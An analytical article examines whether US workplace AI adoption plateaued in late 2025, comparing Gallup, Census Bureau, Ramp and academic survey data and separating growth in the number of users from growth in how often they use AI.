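# Is AI use at work in the United States levelling off? Gallup's late-2025 survey and the evidence since

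## What Gallup asks, and what it reported for late 2025

Gallup, the American polling company, began asking US employees in 2023 how often they use artificial intelligence (AI) in their jobs. It reports the shares who say they use AI at work at least a few times a year (total use), at least a few times a week (frequent use) and every day (daily use). Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, total use rose from 45% to 46%, frequent use from 23% to 26% and daily use from 10% to 12%. *AI Use at Work Rises*, written by Kemp for Gallup, gives the third-quarter figures. The fourth-quarter figures appear together in Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*, a trade-press summary of Gallup's release of 25 January 2026.

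Total use had more than doubled in a little over two years, so when it rose by only one point, growth seemed to have stopped, though this is disputed. The numbers could mean that adoption had levelled off, that existing users were doing more while few people joined them, or that AI was still spreading and the survey had caught a slow quarter. Total use has since reached 53%, in August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's running page of results.

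Total use rose by one percentage point, frequent use by three and daily use by two. Relative to their earlier levels, total use grew by about 2%, frequent use by 13% and daily use by 20%, so the smallest of the three groups grew fastest by this measure. Gallup also rounds to whole numbers, so a published rise from 45% to 46% could reflect a change in the unrounded survey result of anywhere from almost zero to almost two points.

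### Who answers the survey

Gallup draws its respondents from the Gallup Panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. Gallup says the panel has about 100,000 members, about 80,000 of whom it can reach by email. It recruits them by dialing random landline and mobile numbers or picking household addresses at random, and does not accept volunteers. An open panel would mostly attract people who enjoy online surveys, and they may well be keener than average on new software.

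Gallup's workforce survey is a self-administered web questionnaire for panel members aged 18 or over who work full or part time for an organization in the United States. Kemp reported that 23,068 employees completed the third-quarter 2025 survey between 5 and 19 August. The fourth-quarter survey ran from 30 October to 13 November and had 22,368 respondents. Its margin of error was plus or minus one percentage point, according to *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI*, an Associated Press report on the results (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026). A margin of error is the range around a survey figure within which the true value would fall in about 95 of 100 such samples. It reflects only chance differences between samples, not other sources of error.

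One such fault is refusal, since most people whom Gallup approaches decline. Gallup (2022) put the typical recruitment rate at about 10% and the typical response rate for a 15-minute survey, open for a week, at about 40%. At those rates, about 4% of the people first approached answer a given questionnaire. Some groups, including people under 30 and people with no more than a high school education, also leave the panel faster than others. Gallup recruits replacements throughout the year and pays members for most surveys, about $5 on average.

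Gallup then corrects the remaining imbalances in the sample by weighting, which means counting answers from underrepresented groups more heavily and those from overrepresented groups less. This makes the sample match the adult population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. Gallup takes the population figures from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey.

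That list does not include occupation or industry, and AI use differs a great deal between office workers and shop-floor workers. If, among people of the same age and schooling, those with desk jobs are more likely to answer a web survey, the weights would not correct for this, and the estimate of total use would be somewhat too high. Leaving out panel members whom Gallup cannot reach by email probably also raises the estimate. Neither problem much affects a comparison of August with November, as long as the bias stayed about the same.

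A second set of figures for the fourth quarter suggests how much the level can depend on such choices. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, a later Gallup article by Makridis, put total use at 43% among public-sector employees and 41% in the private sector. No weighted average of those two figures can reach the headline 46%. Makridis presumably used a different selection of respondents or different weights, but does not explain the difference. The gap of at least three points is larger than that quarter's change in total use, which is a good reason to compare Gallup's headline figures only with one another.

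### The question and its seven answers

Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, a study of political differences in AI use based on Gallup's individual records, reproduce the wording. Respondents first read a definition: AI means that a computer “does or enhances a task that is normally performed by a person”. Gallup then asks, “How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role”, and offers seven answers. The top one is “daily”, followed by a few times a week, month or year. The last three are for people who use AI once a year, more rarely than that, or not at all (“never”).

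Daily use counts only the top answer. Frequent use adds “a few times a week”, and total use counts the top four answers, so each measure includes the one before it.

Kemp reports in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, the January 2026 release, that 46% of employees were users in Gallup's sense in the fourth quarter and 49% said "never". The remaining 5% or so (between 4% and 6%, allowing for rounding) use AI once a year or less, and Gallup doesn't count them in either group. The share of employees outside total use was therefore 54%, rather than the 49% who said "never". Bloom and Makridis instead count both of the rare-use answers as "never".

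This in-between group is small, but it means total use can rise without any employee using AI for the first time. Gallup counts somebody who moves from once a year to a few times a year as a new user. This may have happened early on. In *AI in the Workplace*, Gallup's 2024 report, Den Houter wrote that nearly seven in ten employees never used AI and that this share was “essentially unchanged” from 2023. Total use rose by six points over the same year. If both statements are true, much of that rise came from people who had already tried AI at least once. But “nearly seven in ten” is imprecise, so the share could have changed by two or three points.

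Gallup's definition of AI is also very broad. It doesn't mention chatbots or generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request), and read literally it would include a spam filter or a pocket calculator. Respondents have to decide for themselves what counts, so a worker who has never thought of the AI built into their software as AI may answer "never". Kemp reported that when Gallup asked AI users in the second quarter of 2025 what they used, more than six in ten named chatbots or virtual assistants, 36% named writing and editing tools, and 14% named coding assistants. Most users evidently had generative AI in mind, but a sizeable minority didn't name a chatbot.

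The question also doesn't specify a period, such as the past week or month. An employee who first tried a chatbot in late October had to estimate a yearly rate from two weeks' experience. Some newcomers probably chose "once a year", which would exclude them from the total use figure until a later survey. Nobody has measured how many did, and the effect was not necessarily larger in November than in August.

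### The series from 2023 to the end of 2025

Gallup asked employees the question once in 2023, once in 2024 and every quarter since the second quarter of 2025. The table's figures for total and frequent use in 2023, daily use in 2024 and all three measures in the second quarter of 2025 come from Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* (June 2025). The 2024 figures for total and frequent use come from Axios' *The jobs where people are using AI the most* (2025). The 2023 figure for daily use comes from Jones's *12% of American workers use artificial intelligence in their roles every day*, a news item on the January release.

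| Survey | Time since the survey before | Total use | Frequent use | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | first survey | 21% | 11% | 4% |
| Q2 2024 | one year | 27% | 12% | 4% |
| Q2 2025 | one year | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Q3 2025 | one quarter | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Q4 2025 | one quarter | 46% | 26% | 12% |

The surveys in the table are not evenly spaced in time, so a chart that plots them at equal distances would mislead. Total use rose 13 points over the four quarters between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, an average of a little over three points a quarter. It rose six points the year before, or one and a half points a quarter. The five-point rise in the third quarter of 2025 was unusually fast compared with those averages. The one-point rise in the fourth quarter was slow, though not far from the average pace of 2023 to 2024.

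The early surveys show only average growth. Growth within those two years may have been steady, or it may have come in bursts separated by flat quarters that the surveys missed. When Gallup published its January release, the series included only two single-quarter changes, gains of five points and one point, which gave little basis for judging what a normal quarter looks like.

Frequent and daily use hardly changed between the first two surveys, while total use was already growing, but both rose in every survey after that. In the fourth quarter of 2025, frequent use rose three percentage points and daily use rose two, close to the third quarter's gains of four and two.

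### Breadth and depth

AI use in a workforce can grow in breadth, which is how many workers use it at all, or in depth, which is how often or how much those workers use it. Total use measures breadth. Frequent and daily use reflect both, because Gallup reports them as shares of all employees, including those who don't use AI. They rise when existing users turn to AI more often, but also when new users start out using it heavily.

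The share of AI users who are frequent users is a closer measure of depth. It rose from about 51% in the third quarter (23 out of 45) to about 57% in the fourth (26 out of 46). The share of users who use AI daily rose from about 22% to 26%. Occasional users, who use AI a few times a month or a few times a year, fell from 22% of all employees to 20%. Total use therefore rose one point because frequent use rose three points and occasional use fell two.

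Even these ratios capture only part of the depth of AI use, since the highest frequency on Gallup's scale is "daily". O'Brien and Sanders describe a 70-year-old sales associate at a Home Depot store in Florida who consults an AI assistant on his phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions about electrical supplies. He would give Gallup the same answer as a colleague who asks one question each morning. If daily users doubled the amount of work they did with AI, none of the three measures would change.

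Gallup's published figures also can't confirm that existing users were using AI more, because they are a repeated cross-section, which compares totals from successive surveys without following each person from one to the next. The totals show only the net result of people starting and stopping. A one-point rise in total use could mean that 1% of employees took up AI and nobody gave it up, or that 6% took it up and 5% gave it up. Similarly, frequent use may have risen because occasional users began using AI more often, or because some of them stopped while newcomers went straight to weekly use.

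Gallup's individual records could be used to distinguish these cases, because Gallup often surveys the same people again. In Bloom and Makridis's sample from 2024 and 2025, roughly 70% of respondents appear at least twice. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, traced individual employees' moves between never, occasional and frequent use, with data on more than 30,000 people from 2023 to early 2026. Gallup's quarterly releases do not report these moves.

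### How Gallup described the quarter

Kemp put frequent use in the headline of the January release and began by saying that employees already using AI “used it slightly more often” than in the previous quarter. This claim compares the same people at two dates. The totals in the release are consistent with it but cannot establish it on their own.

Kemp called total use “flat in Q4 after sharp increases earlier in the trend” and concluded that overall adoption “appears to be slowing”, even as use continues to deepen in parts of the workforce. Kemp suggested that the wide differences between industries and types of job might help explain the slowdown.

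The release also reports organizational adoption, the share of employees who say their employer has integrated AI tools. It was 38%, compared with 37% in the third quarter, and Kemp judged that it had “not changed meaningfully”. Another 41% said their employer had not integrated AI tools, and 21% did not know. Comparable figures go back only to August 2025, when Gallup added “don't know” as an answer and 37% said yes. Through the second quarter of 2025, respondents had to choose between yes and no, and 44% said yes that May.

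Journalists interpreted the same release differently. Jones wrote that the numbers of daily, frequent and total users had all grown, and Becker's Hospital Review also reported increases in every measure. In a passage about technology workers, O'Brien and Sanders saw indications that adoption “could be starting to plateau”. TechRadar, a technology news site, took the figures to mean that adoption in general was flattening. Kemp had not gone that far. “Flat” described one quarter, and “appears to be slowing” was a cautious remark about the pace of growth. A plateau, meaning a lasting halt or near-halt in the growth of total use, is a stronger claim and needs evidence from more than one quarter.

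## The case that adoption has levelled off

### TechRadar's reading of Gallup

On 27 January 2026, two days after Gallup's release, TechRadar's *Is AI adoption at work flatlining?* said that adoption could be “flatlining after an initial burst of excitement”. It cited flat total use, the large share of workers who never use AI, and a rise of “just” two percentage points in daily use.

Total use barely changed, which is fair evidence of a slow quarter. But daily use rose by a fifth, and four such quarters in a row would double the number of daily users. Because the figures are rounded, the true increase could be anywhere from about a tenth to about a third, though even a tenth per quarter is rapid growth.

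TechRadar also forecast that existing users would come to rely on AI more often before many other workers started using it. This is milder than the headline, since it assumes that the others will eventually follow. The forecast drew partly on a separate study by Hitachi Vantara, a data-storage company, which found that 98% of companies were using, piloting or exploring AI and that 42% considered themselves mature in handling data. The 98% includes both companies that are only looking into AI and companies that use it everywhere, so it doesn't show whether more employees are starting to use AI.

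The article also said that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" on their generative AI investments, and blamed gaps in infrastructure. TechRadar named no source, but the number and wording match *The GenAI Divide*, a mid-2025 report by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers on whether companies' generative AI projects had measurably affected profit. A company can earn nothing from its AI project while most of its staff use a chatbot every day, so the 95% does not measure adoption either.

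O'Brien and Sanders, covering the same Gallup release for the Associated Press, began with the “remarkable pace” at which Americans had taken up AI at work. They compared late 2025 with 2023, while TechRadar compared it with the previous quarter, and both descriptions are accurate. O'Brien and Sanders saw a possible plateau only in the technology sector, where about six in ten workers were already frequent users. Growth has to slow in a sector with so many users, whatever happens in the wider workforce, where more than half of employees were still outside Gallup's count of total users.

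One slow quarter in one survey is weak evidence of a plateau. Several other sources, which The Economist had brought together two months earlier, provide stronger evidence.

### The Economist's broader argument

The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* provides independent evidence, since it came out in late November 2025, before Gallup published its fourth-quarter figures. It estimated from Census Bureau data that the share of Americans using AI at work, with each firm weighted by its number of employees, had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. Use had dropped sharply at firms with more than 250 employees. The share of workers using AI had fallen from 46% in June to 37% in September in an academic survey. In data from Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses, the share of firms paying for AI had risen to 40% early in 2025 and then levelled off. Daily use of generative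 AI at work had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year in the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of US adults.

The Economist was mainly concerned about investment. It expected big technology companies to spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. JPMorgan Chase estimated that they would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify that spending, up from about $50 billion at the time, and most of that revenue would have to come from businesses.

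Some of the magazine's explanations imply only a pause in adoption. Trade wars, falling immigration and uncertainty about interest rates may have led firms to postpone investment. New technology also tends to spread at an uneven pace. US households' adoption of computers slowed in the late 1980s before surging in the 1990s.

Reluctant managers would be a longer-lasting obstacle. The Economist suggested that middle managers who fear for their jobs might start AI projects to satisfy their bosses and quietly wind them down later. In a survey by Dayforce, a software company, 87% of executives used AI on the job, compared with 57% of managers and 27% of other employees. But the survey measured use at one moment, so it can't show whether anyone was cutting back. Executives may also use AI more because they do a lot of the writing and summarizing that chatbots are good at.

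The Economist's last explanation was that disappointing returns might lead potential users to hold off. In a poll of executives by Deloitte and Hong Kong University, 45% said that AI projects had returned less than they expected and 10% said more. Shares in companies that Goldman Sachs expected to gain most from AI had trailed the market. But the magazine also gave a more hopeful reading, that installing new systems can lower productivity for a while before raising it. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls this pattern the “productivity J-curve”. If AI follows it, poor early returns would be normal even if most firms end up using the technology.

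All of these explanations take the slowdown for granted, so the argument depends on whether the underlying series really show one.

### The Census Bureau's survey of firms

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the official source. The Census Bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million US firms into groups of 200,000 and surveys one group every two weeks, so each firm receives the survey every 12 weeks. About 20,000 firms, or one in ten, answered each survey in late 2025, according to the Federal Reserve staff note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

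Until November 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI “in producing goods or services” in the last two weeks, giving examples such as machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Allen, who averages four surveys at a time to smooth out the swings, found that the share grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to about 9.6%. Allen also found that growth slowed in the second quarter of 2025, both overall and in most of the large industries, although AI use in the financial sector kept rising to the end of the series.

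The slowdown looked worse in July, when the Census figure fell to 8.4% from 9.3% in June, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July*. By September the figure was above its June level, so the July drop was not enough to show that adoption was declining.

The fall in AI use at large firms got the most attention. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart of it, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced and later updated. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) shows that use at firms with 250 or more employees, averaged over six surveys, peaked at around 14% in July 2025 and fell to about 12% by August.

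These firms make up only 2.2% of responses in Allen's breakdown, or roughly 440 firms each fortnight. If they were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about three points for a single survey and a little over one point for a six-survey average. The two-point fall may therefore have been real, but it is barely large enough to distinguish from sampling error.

The Economist's estimate is weighted by employment, so it depends heavily on the same few hundred firms, because companies of that size employ 56% of workers. A one-point fall in the estimate could easily be chance. The 11% is the share of workers whose *employer* reported using AI to produce goods or services, so one employer's answer may add thousands of workers who never use AI or leave out many who do.

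### The change of question in November 2025

On 17 November 2025 the Census Bureau changed the wording of its question on business AI use from “in producing goods or services” to “in any of its business functions”. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's reasons. Some respondents had thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as producing goods or services. Others had answered no but, when interviewers probed further, mentioned using AI in hiring, accounting or project management.

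*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists 17.3% for the first survey with the new wording. By the end of the year the figure was about 18%. The jump from 10% happened within weeks and coincided with the rewording, so hardly any of it can reflect new use of AI.

The old figures also can't be scaled up by a single multiplier to match the new ones. Allen calculates that the switch to the new question raised the reported rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The right multiplier therefore depends on the mix of firms and on what they were using AI for, both of which change over time. The switch also changed the pattern by firm size. Firms with up to four employees reported more use than slightly larger ones under the old question, but not under the new one.

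The old series stopped in the autumn of 2025, just when The Economist argued that business use was falling. The 18% at year-end therefore cannot show whether the fall continued, stopped or reversed. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, wrote that a Census economist had opposed the new wording because the Bureau would no longer be able to track growth since 2023.

The new series covers the months around Gallup's slow quarter. From mid-November to early February the readings varied between 17.2% and 18.9%, and the survey period that ended on 8 February gave 17.5%, barely above the first reading. This is the best support in the Census data for a pause. The figure then rose to 19.8% in April, 21.7% at the end of June and 24.6% in the period ending on 4 October 2026. At firms with 250 or more employees, use rose from around 30% in February to about 40% in October, by Willison's six-survey average.

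Firms had expected this. In late 2025, slightly more than 20% told the survey they thought they would use AI in the next six months. Their earlier expectations had been accurate. About 9% of firms expected early in 2025 to use AI, and Allen found that actual use matched this by the end of June. So in December 2025 there was already an official forecast of growth that counted against The Economist's argument.

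In October 2026 the Bureau reworded the question again. To comply with an executive order, it now asks about “Super Intelligence or SI”, with a note that this was formerly called AI. The examples are also new. The two readings since then are 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have had little effect so far.

### The survey of workers that fell from 46% to 37%

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) ran the academic survey in The Economist's list and reported it in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026, or around 4,200 people a wave. The respondents came from Dynata, a company that supplies participants for online surveys. The researchers defined generative AI, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples, and then asked, “Do you use generative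 AI for your job?” The Real-Time Population Survey uses the same question. It sets no minimum frequency and covers only generative AI, so the level of use it measures is not comparable with Gallup's figure for total use.

An earlier version of the paper reported use at 30.1% in December 2024, 43.2% in spring 2025 and 45.9% in June and July. With 4,200 respondents, the margin of error is about 1.5 points, so chance cannot explain a fall to 37% by September. If the drop were real, one in five users would have stopped using AI at work within a few months, yet Gallup's total use rose from 40% to 45% over much the same period. The drop seems more likely to come from a change in who answered the survey than from a decline that Gallup missed.

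The July 2026 version of the paper makes the fall look even more doubtful. Hartley and colleagues now put adoption at about 30% by the end of March 2025 and in the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of that year, which rules out a peak of 46% in June. They still mention a decline late in 2025, but it must be much smaller than nine points. New weights may explain the revision, since they adjust their sample to match the workforce in education, age and race.

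Hartley and colleagues' remaining claim, that adoption was “plateauing” in the second half of 2025, is the most direct evidence for the levelling-off view because it is based on responses from workers over two quarters. They connect it with a decline in Google searches for “ChatGPT” and “Gemini”, but this adds little, since people who use a chatbot regularly don't need to search for its name. The Real-Time Population Survey, which used the same question, showed no such halt.

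### Ramp's payment records

Ramp bases its index on the card payments, bills and receipts of more than 85,000 US businesses that use its services, rather than on a questionnaire. A business counts as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product or service.

Reports that adoption had levelled off appeared as early as June 2025, when Mousicos wrote in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* that Ramp's index of business AI adoption had stopped rising after ten months of growth. The index dipped that month and recovered in July. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* put it at 44.8% in October 2025, and a month later Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* put it at 45%. In December it rose by 1.6 points, the largest monthly increase since April.

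Kharazian had been cautious about November's flat adoption figure. He noted that adoption had slipped in finance and technology but had risen in retail, construction and manufacturing, where it was lower. He thought growth would pick up if the models improved or if other firms copied early adopters' best uses, and he considered both likely.

Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* says the index had reached 50.4% by March 2026. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) gives the latest reading, 56.8% for October. The table shows Ramp's figures beside the Census Bureau's, as Kent Applied lists them, using the first survey period that ended in each month.

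| Month | Census Bureau: firms using AI in any business function | Ramp: customers paying for AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 17.3% | 45% |
| December 2025 | 17.8% | 46.6% |
| March 2026 | 18.9% | 50.4% |
| September 2026 | 23.8% | 55.9% |
| October 2026 | 24.6% | 56.8% |

Both measures kept rising, but more slowly than before. The Census figure grew by about 40% in eleven months, compared with 68% in the last year of the old series, though the change in wording makes this comparison rough. Ramp reported in the spring that adoption had nearly doubled since the start of 2025. If so, its index gained almost 20 points in the first ten months of 2025 and 12 points in the next twelve months. The Economist was right that growth had slowed since early 2025, but neither series shows a lasting halt.

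The level of Ramp's index needs more caution than its direction. The index showed that more than half of the businesses that use Ramp paid for AI, but in October 2026 the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) summarized this as more than half of all businesses. Ramp's customers may well be quicker than most businesses to buy new software. Ramp's customer base is also growing, so some of the increase could come from new customers who already paid for AI when they joined. On the other hand, the index understates AI use by missing free tools, employees' personal accounts and AI features built into other software.

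In mid-2026, Ramp wrote in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the share of businesses using AI was “rapidly approaching 100%” and that the company would now concentrate on how much they spend instead. At the time, Ramp's own index still put the share well short of 60%.

Another difficulty for The Economist's argument is that the measures slowed at different times. Growth in the Census series slowed in the second quarter of 2025. Ramp's index stalled in June and again in November. Hartley and colleagues place their plateau in the second half of the year, yet Gallup recorded its fastest growth in the third quarter and almost none in the fourth. If trade wars or disappointing returns had been holding back the whole economy, the measures should have slowed at about the same time. The scattered pauses look more like ordinary noise in the data, on top of a gradual slowdown.

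### Why firm surveys give 18% or 78%

For the end of 2025, the Census Bureau reported that 18% of firms used AI, while the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty gave 78%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Atlanta Fed recruits senior executives by telephone, checks their identities and sends them a monthly online questionnaire, without payment. About 1,000 respond. In November 2025 the survey asked them which of seven kinds of AI technology their firms used, including text generation with large language models, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and “other”. When Allen wrote in April 2026, the Atlanta Fed had asked these questions only once, so the survey could not show whether use was rising or had levelled off.

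The 78% figure is weighted by employment, so it estimates the share of workers whose firms use AI. In a hypothetical economy with 99 firms of 10 employees each and one firm of 1,000, if the large firm and ten of the small ones use AI, then 11% of firms use it, but those firms employ 55% of workers. In the real economy, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms and employ 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees employ 56%. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI.

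People took the Atlanta figure for a share of firms. John Haltiwanger, an economist who works with the Census Bureau on its AI questions, said in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that the figure had added to the sense that AI was arriving very fast.

Weighting explains only part of the gap, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's data by employment, which raises the figure from 18% to 32%. That is still 46 points below the Atlanta Fed's employment-weighted estimate. The Atlanta Fed's figure is 69% even without employment weighting, so its sample must differ from the Bureau's in other ways.

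The Atlanta and Census results differ partly because the surveys draw on different firms. Companies with 250 or more employees supply 27% of the Atlanta responses and about 2% of the Census responses. Haltiwanger reported that among larger firms in industries that use AI heavily, the Census data gave adoption rates of 50% to 70%, close to those from the executive surveys.

Differences in the questions probably explain much of the remaining gap. The Atlanta survey lists seven technologies, which helps respondents remember what they use and lets a manufacturer count its robots, while the Census Bureau asks one yes-or-no question about the last two weeks. The Atlanta figure falls to 54% if it includes only large language models. Allen adds that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

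### What a flat count of firms can and cannot say about workers

The Census counts a firm as soon as it uses AI in some part of the business, so a firm could go from one team with a chatbot to every employee using AI daily without changing the figure. Many firms could still expand their use in late 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Ramp's index has the same limitation. Ramp reports that the median firm paying for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month in September 2026, which is not enough to buy every employee a typical $20 subscription.

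Employees can also use AI before their employer does. The Census working paper reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. O'Brien and Sanders interviewed a Home Depot store associate whose employer had neither asked him to use AI nor tried to stop him.

The people who fill in the Census form for their firms probably miss much of their coworkers' AI use. The 23% of firms that reported workers using AI employed 41% of the workforce. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 35% of all workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. For both figures to be right, more than four in five employees at those firms would have to use it in a given week, which is hard to believe of any large company.

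The national count of firms using AI mostly reflects firms with fewer than 20 employees, which make up about 90% of all firms but employ only about a fifth of workers. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), AI use did not change significantly at these firms between December 2025 and May 2026, which held the national figure down, while use rose at larger firms. A long halt in the number of firms using AI would still matter, because employees at the remaining firms would have to find their own tools, pay for them and perhaps hide them.

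## The case that existing users are doing more while few new users join

AI can do more of a company's work without gaining new users if existing users turn to it more often. According to Kemp, this happened in the fourth quarter of 2025, when the number of users almost stopped growing but frequent use grew about as fast as it had in the rest of the year.

### Four bands of use

Gallup's three measures overlap, but subtracting each one from the next broader one gives four separate bands.

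| How often employees used AI at work | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 10% | 12% | +2 |
| A few times a week | 13% | 14% | +1 |
| A few times a month or a year | 22% | 20% | −2 |
| Once a year or less, or never | 55% | 54% | −1 |

Both groups of frequent users grew while the group of occasional users shrank from 22% to 20%, as one would expect if occasional users were becoming frequent ones. But those two percentages each come from subtracting one rounded figure from another, so the true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost four points.

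Makridis reports the same series to one decimal place for workers aged 20 to 65. Frequent use rose from 22.3% to 25.0% and occasional use fell from 20.7% to 18.8%, so total use rose by 0.8 points, from 43.0% to 43.8%. The levels are a little lower than Gallup's headline figures, but the changes are nearly identical, so rounding did not create the pattern.

The pattern also seems to span many occupations. Makridis compared the middle two quarters of 2025 with the two quarters that followed and found that frequent use had grown in most occupations, while occasional use was flat or falling in nearly all of them. In arts and media jobs, occasional use fell by about six points. Kemp found that frequent use rose among leaders, managers and ordinary employees. The clearest case was the technology industry, where total use rose from 76% to 77% and frequent use from 50% to 57%.

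### How much of the rise came from depth

Frequent use equals total use multiplied by the share of users who are frequent, which rose from 51.1% to 56.5%. To divide the three-point rise in frequent use between breadth and depth, one can hold each factor at its two-quarter average while the other changes:

- **Breadth:** total use rose by 1 point, and on average 53.8% of users were frequent, which gives 0.5 points.
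- **Depth:** the frequent share rose by 5.4 points, and total use averaged 45.5%, which gives 2.5 points.

Depth therefore accounted for about five-sixths of the rise. It also accounted for about 1.8 points of the two-point rise in daily use.

Because these numbers are rounded, breadth could have contributed anything from zero to 1.1 points, and depth anything from 0.9 to 4. At one extreme, breadth would account for slightly more than half of the rise, but Makridis's figures make that unlikely. In them, breadth accounts for 0.4 points of a 2.7-point rise and depth for 2.3, almost the same proportions as in the headline figures.

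The same calculation for Gallup's earlier surveys shows how unusual the fourth quarter was.

| Period | Rise in frequent use, in points | From breadth | From depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 to Q2 2024 | 1 | 2.9 | −1.9 |
| Q2 2024 to Q2 2025 | 7 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Q2 2025 to Q3 2025 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Q3 2025 to Q4 2025 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In the first year, total use of AI grew much faster than frequent use, so the average user used it less often. From then until the third quarter of 2025, frequent use grew mostly because more workers were using AI. In the fourth quarter, growth in total use contributed almost nothing, and for the first time in the series, most of the rise in frequent use came from a larger share of users using AI frequently.

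The contribution from depth rose from 1.5 to 2.5 points, or from 1.4 to 2.3 on Makridis's figures. This change was smaller than the one in breadth, and chance differences between samples could produce it. Growth in depth may therefore not have sped up, which agrees with Kemp's remark that frequent use was growing at its usual pace.

### Two ways to get the same totals

Depth in this calculation can rise even if no existing user starts using AI more often, because Gallup's totals don't follow individuals. The two tables below show how, using invented data. Each tracks 100 employees from the third quarter to the fourth and matches Gallup's rounded figures exactly. "Non-users" includes the few people who use AI once a year or less.

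In the first table, occasional users become frequent users:

| Group in Q3 | Non-users in Q4 | Occasional in Q4 | Frequent in Q4 | Total in Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 54 | 1 | 0 | 55 |
| Occasional | 0 | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Frequent | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| **Total in Q4** | **54** | **20** | **26** | **100** |

In the second, some occasional users stop and new people start as frequent users:

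| Group in Q3 | Non-users in Q4 | Occasional in Q4 | Frequent in Q4 | Total in Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 52 | 0 | 3 | 55 |
| Occasional | 2 | 20 | 0 | 22 |
| Frequent | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| **Total in Q4** | **54** | **20** | **26** | **100** |

Kemp's description fits the first table, where three existing users increase their use and one person starts using AI. In the second table, no existing users increase their use, while three people start using AI and two stop. The breadth-and-depth calculation still gives 0.5 and 2.5 points for both tables because it uses only the totals.

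Many other combinations of moves would also fit the totals, because employees can move between three groups in six ways and the totals provide only two independent equations. Hiring, retirements and job losses between surveys add more unknowns.

### What Gallup's repeat respondents show

Comparing the same people's answers in successive quarters would help tell these cases apart. Makridis, who works at Gallup, has published a table showing how people moved between groups from one survey to the next, based on 46,067 pairs of answers from 2023 to early 2026. It gives each move as a percentage of the starting group. The last column below converts these percentages into numbers of people, using each group's size in Makridis's sample in the third quarter of 2025.

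| Move between surveys | Share of starting group | People per 100 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Non-user to occasional | 16.2% | 9.2 |
| Non-user to frequent | 8.4% | 4.8 |
| Occasional to frequent | 27.9% | 5.8 |
| Occasional to non-user | 17.5% | 3.6 |
| Frequent to occasional | 15.5% | 3.5 |
| Frequent to non-user | 7.1% | 1.6 |

Makridis concludes that growth since 2024 came mainly from occasional users who became frequent users, rather than from new adopters. Occasional users were more than three times as likely as non-users to become frequent users by the next survey. But there were nearly three times as many non-users, so the two groups supplied similar numbers of new frequent users, with 5.8 per 100 employees coming from occasional users and 4.8 from non-users. After subtracting the people who moved the other way, non-users contributed more, at 3.2 per 100 employees compared with 2.3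 from occasional users.

The table combines surveys taken three months apart with surveys taken a year apart, so these numbers do not show what happened in the fourth quarter itself. Over a year, someone can start using AI occasionally and become a frequent user between two surveys, which makes them look like a non-user who went straight to frequent use. At the combined rates, total use would have risen by almost nine points in the fourth quarter, but it rose by less than one.

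Makridis also charts the rates of upward movement for each survey. The share of occasional users who became frequent users reached about one in three in the second quarter of 2025 and had fallen to around one in four by early 2026. If the rate for the fourth quarter lay between those two, five to seven of every 100 employees moved from occasional to frequent use. That rules out anything like the second invented table, in which nobody made that move, and is the best available evidence for Kemp's claim that existing users were using AI more.

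The chart leaves out people who cut back or stopped, so it doesn't show how much more existing users used AI on balance. Frequent use rose by only 2.7 points in Makridis's sample, so many frequent users must have started using AI less often in the same quarter.

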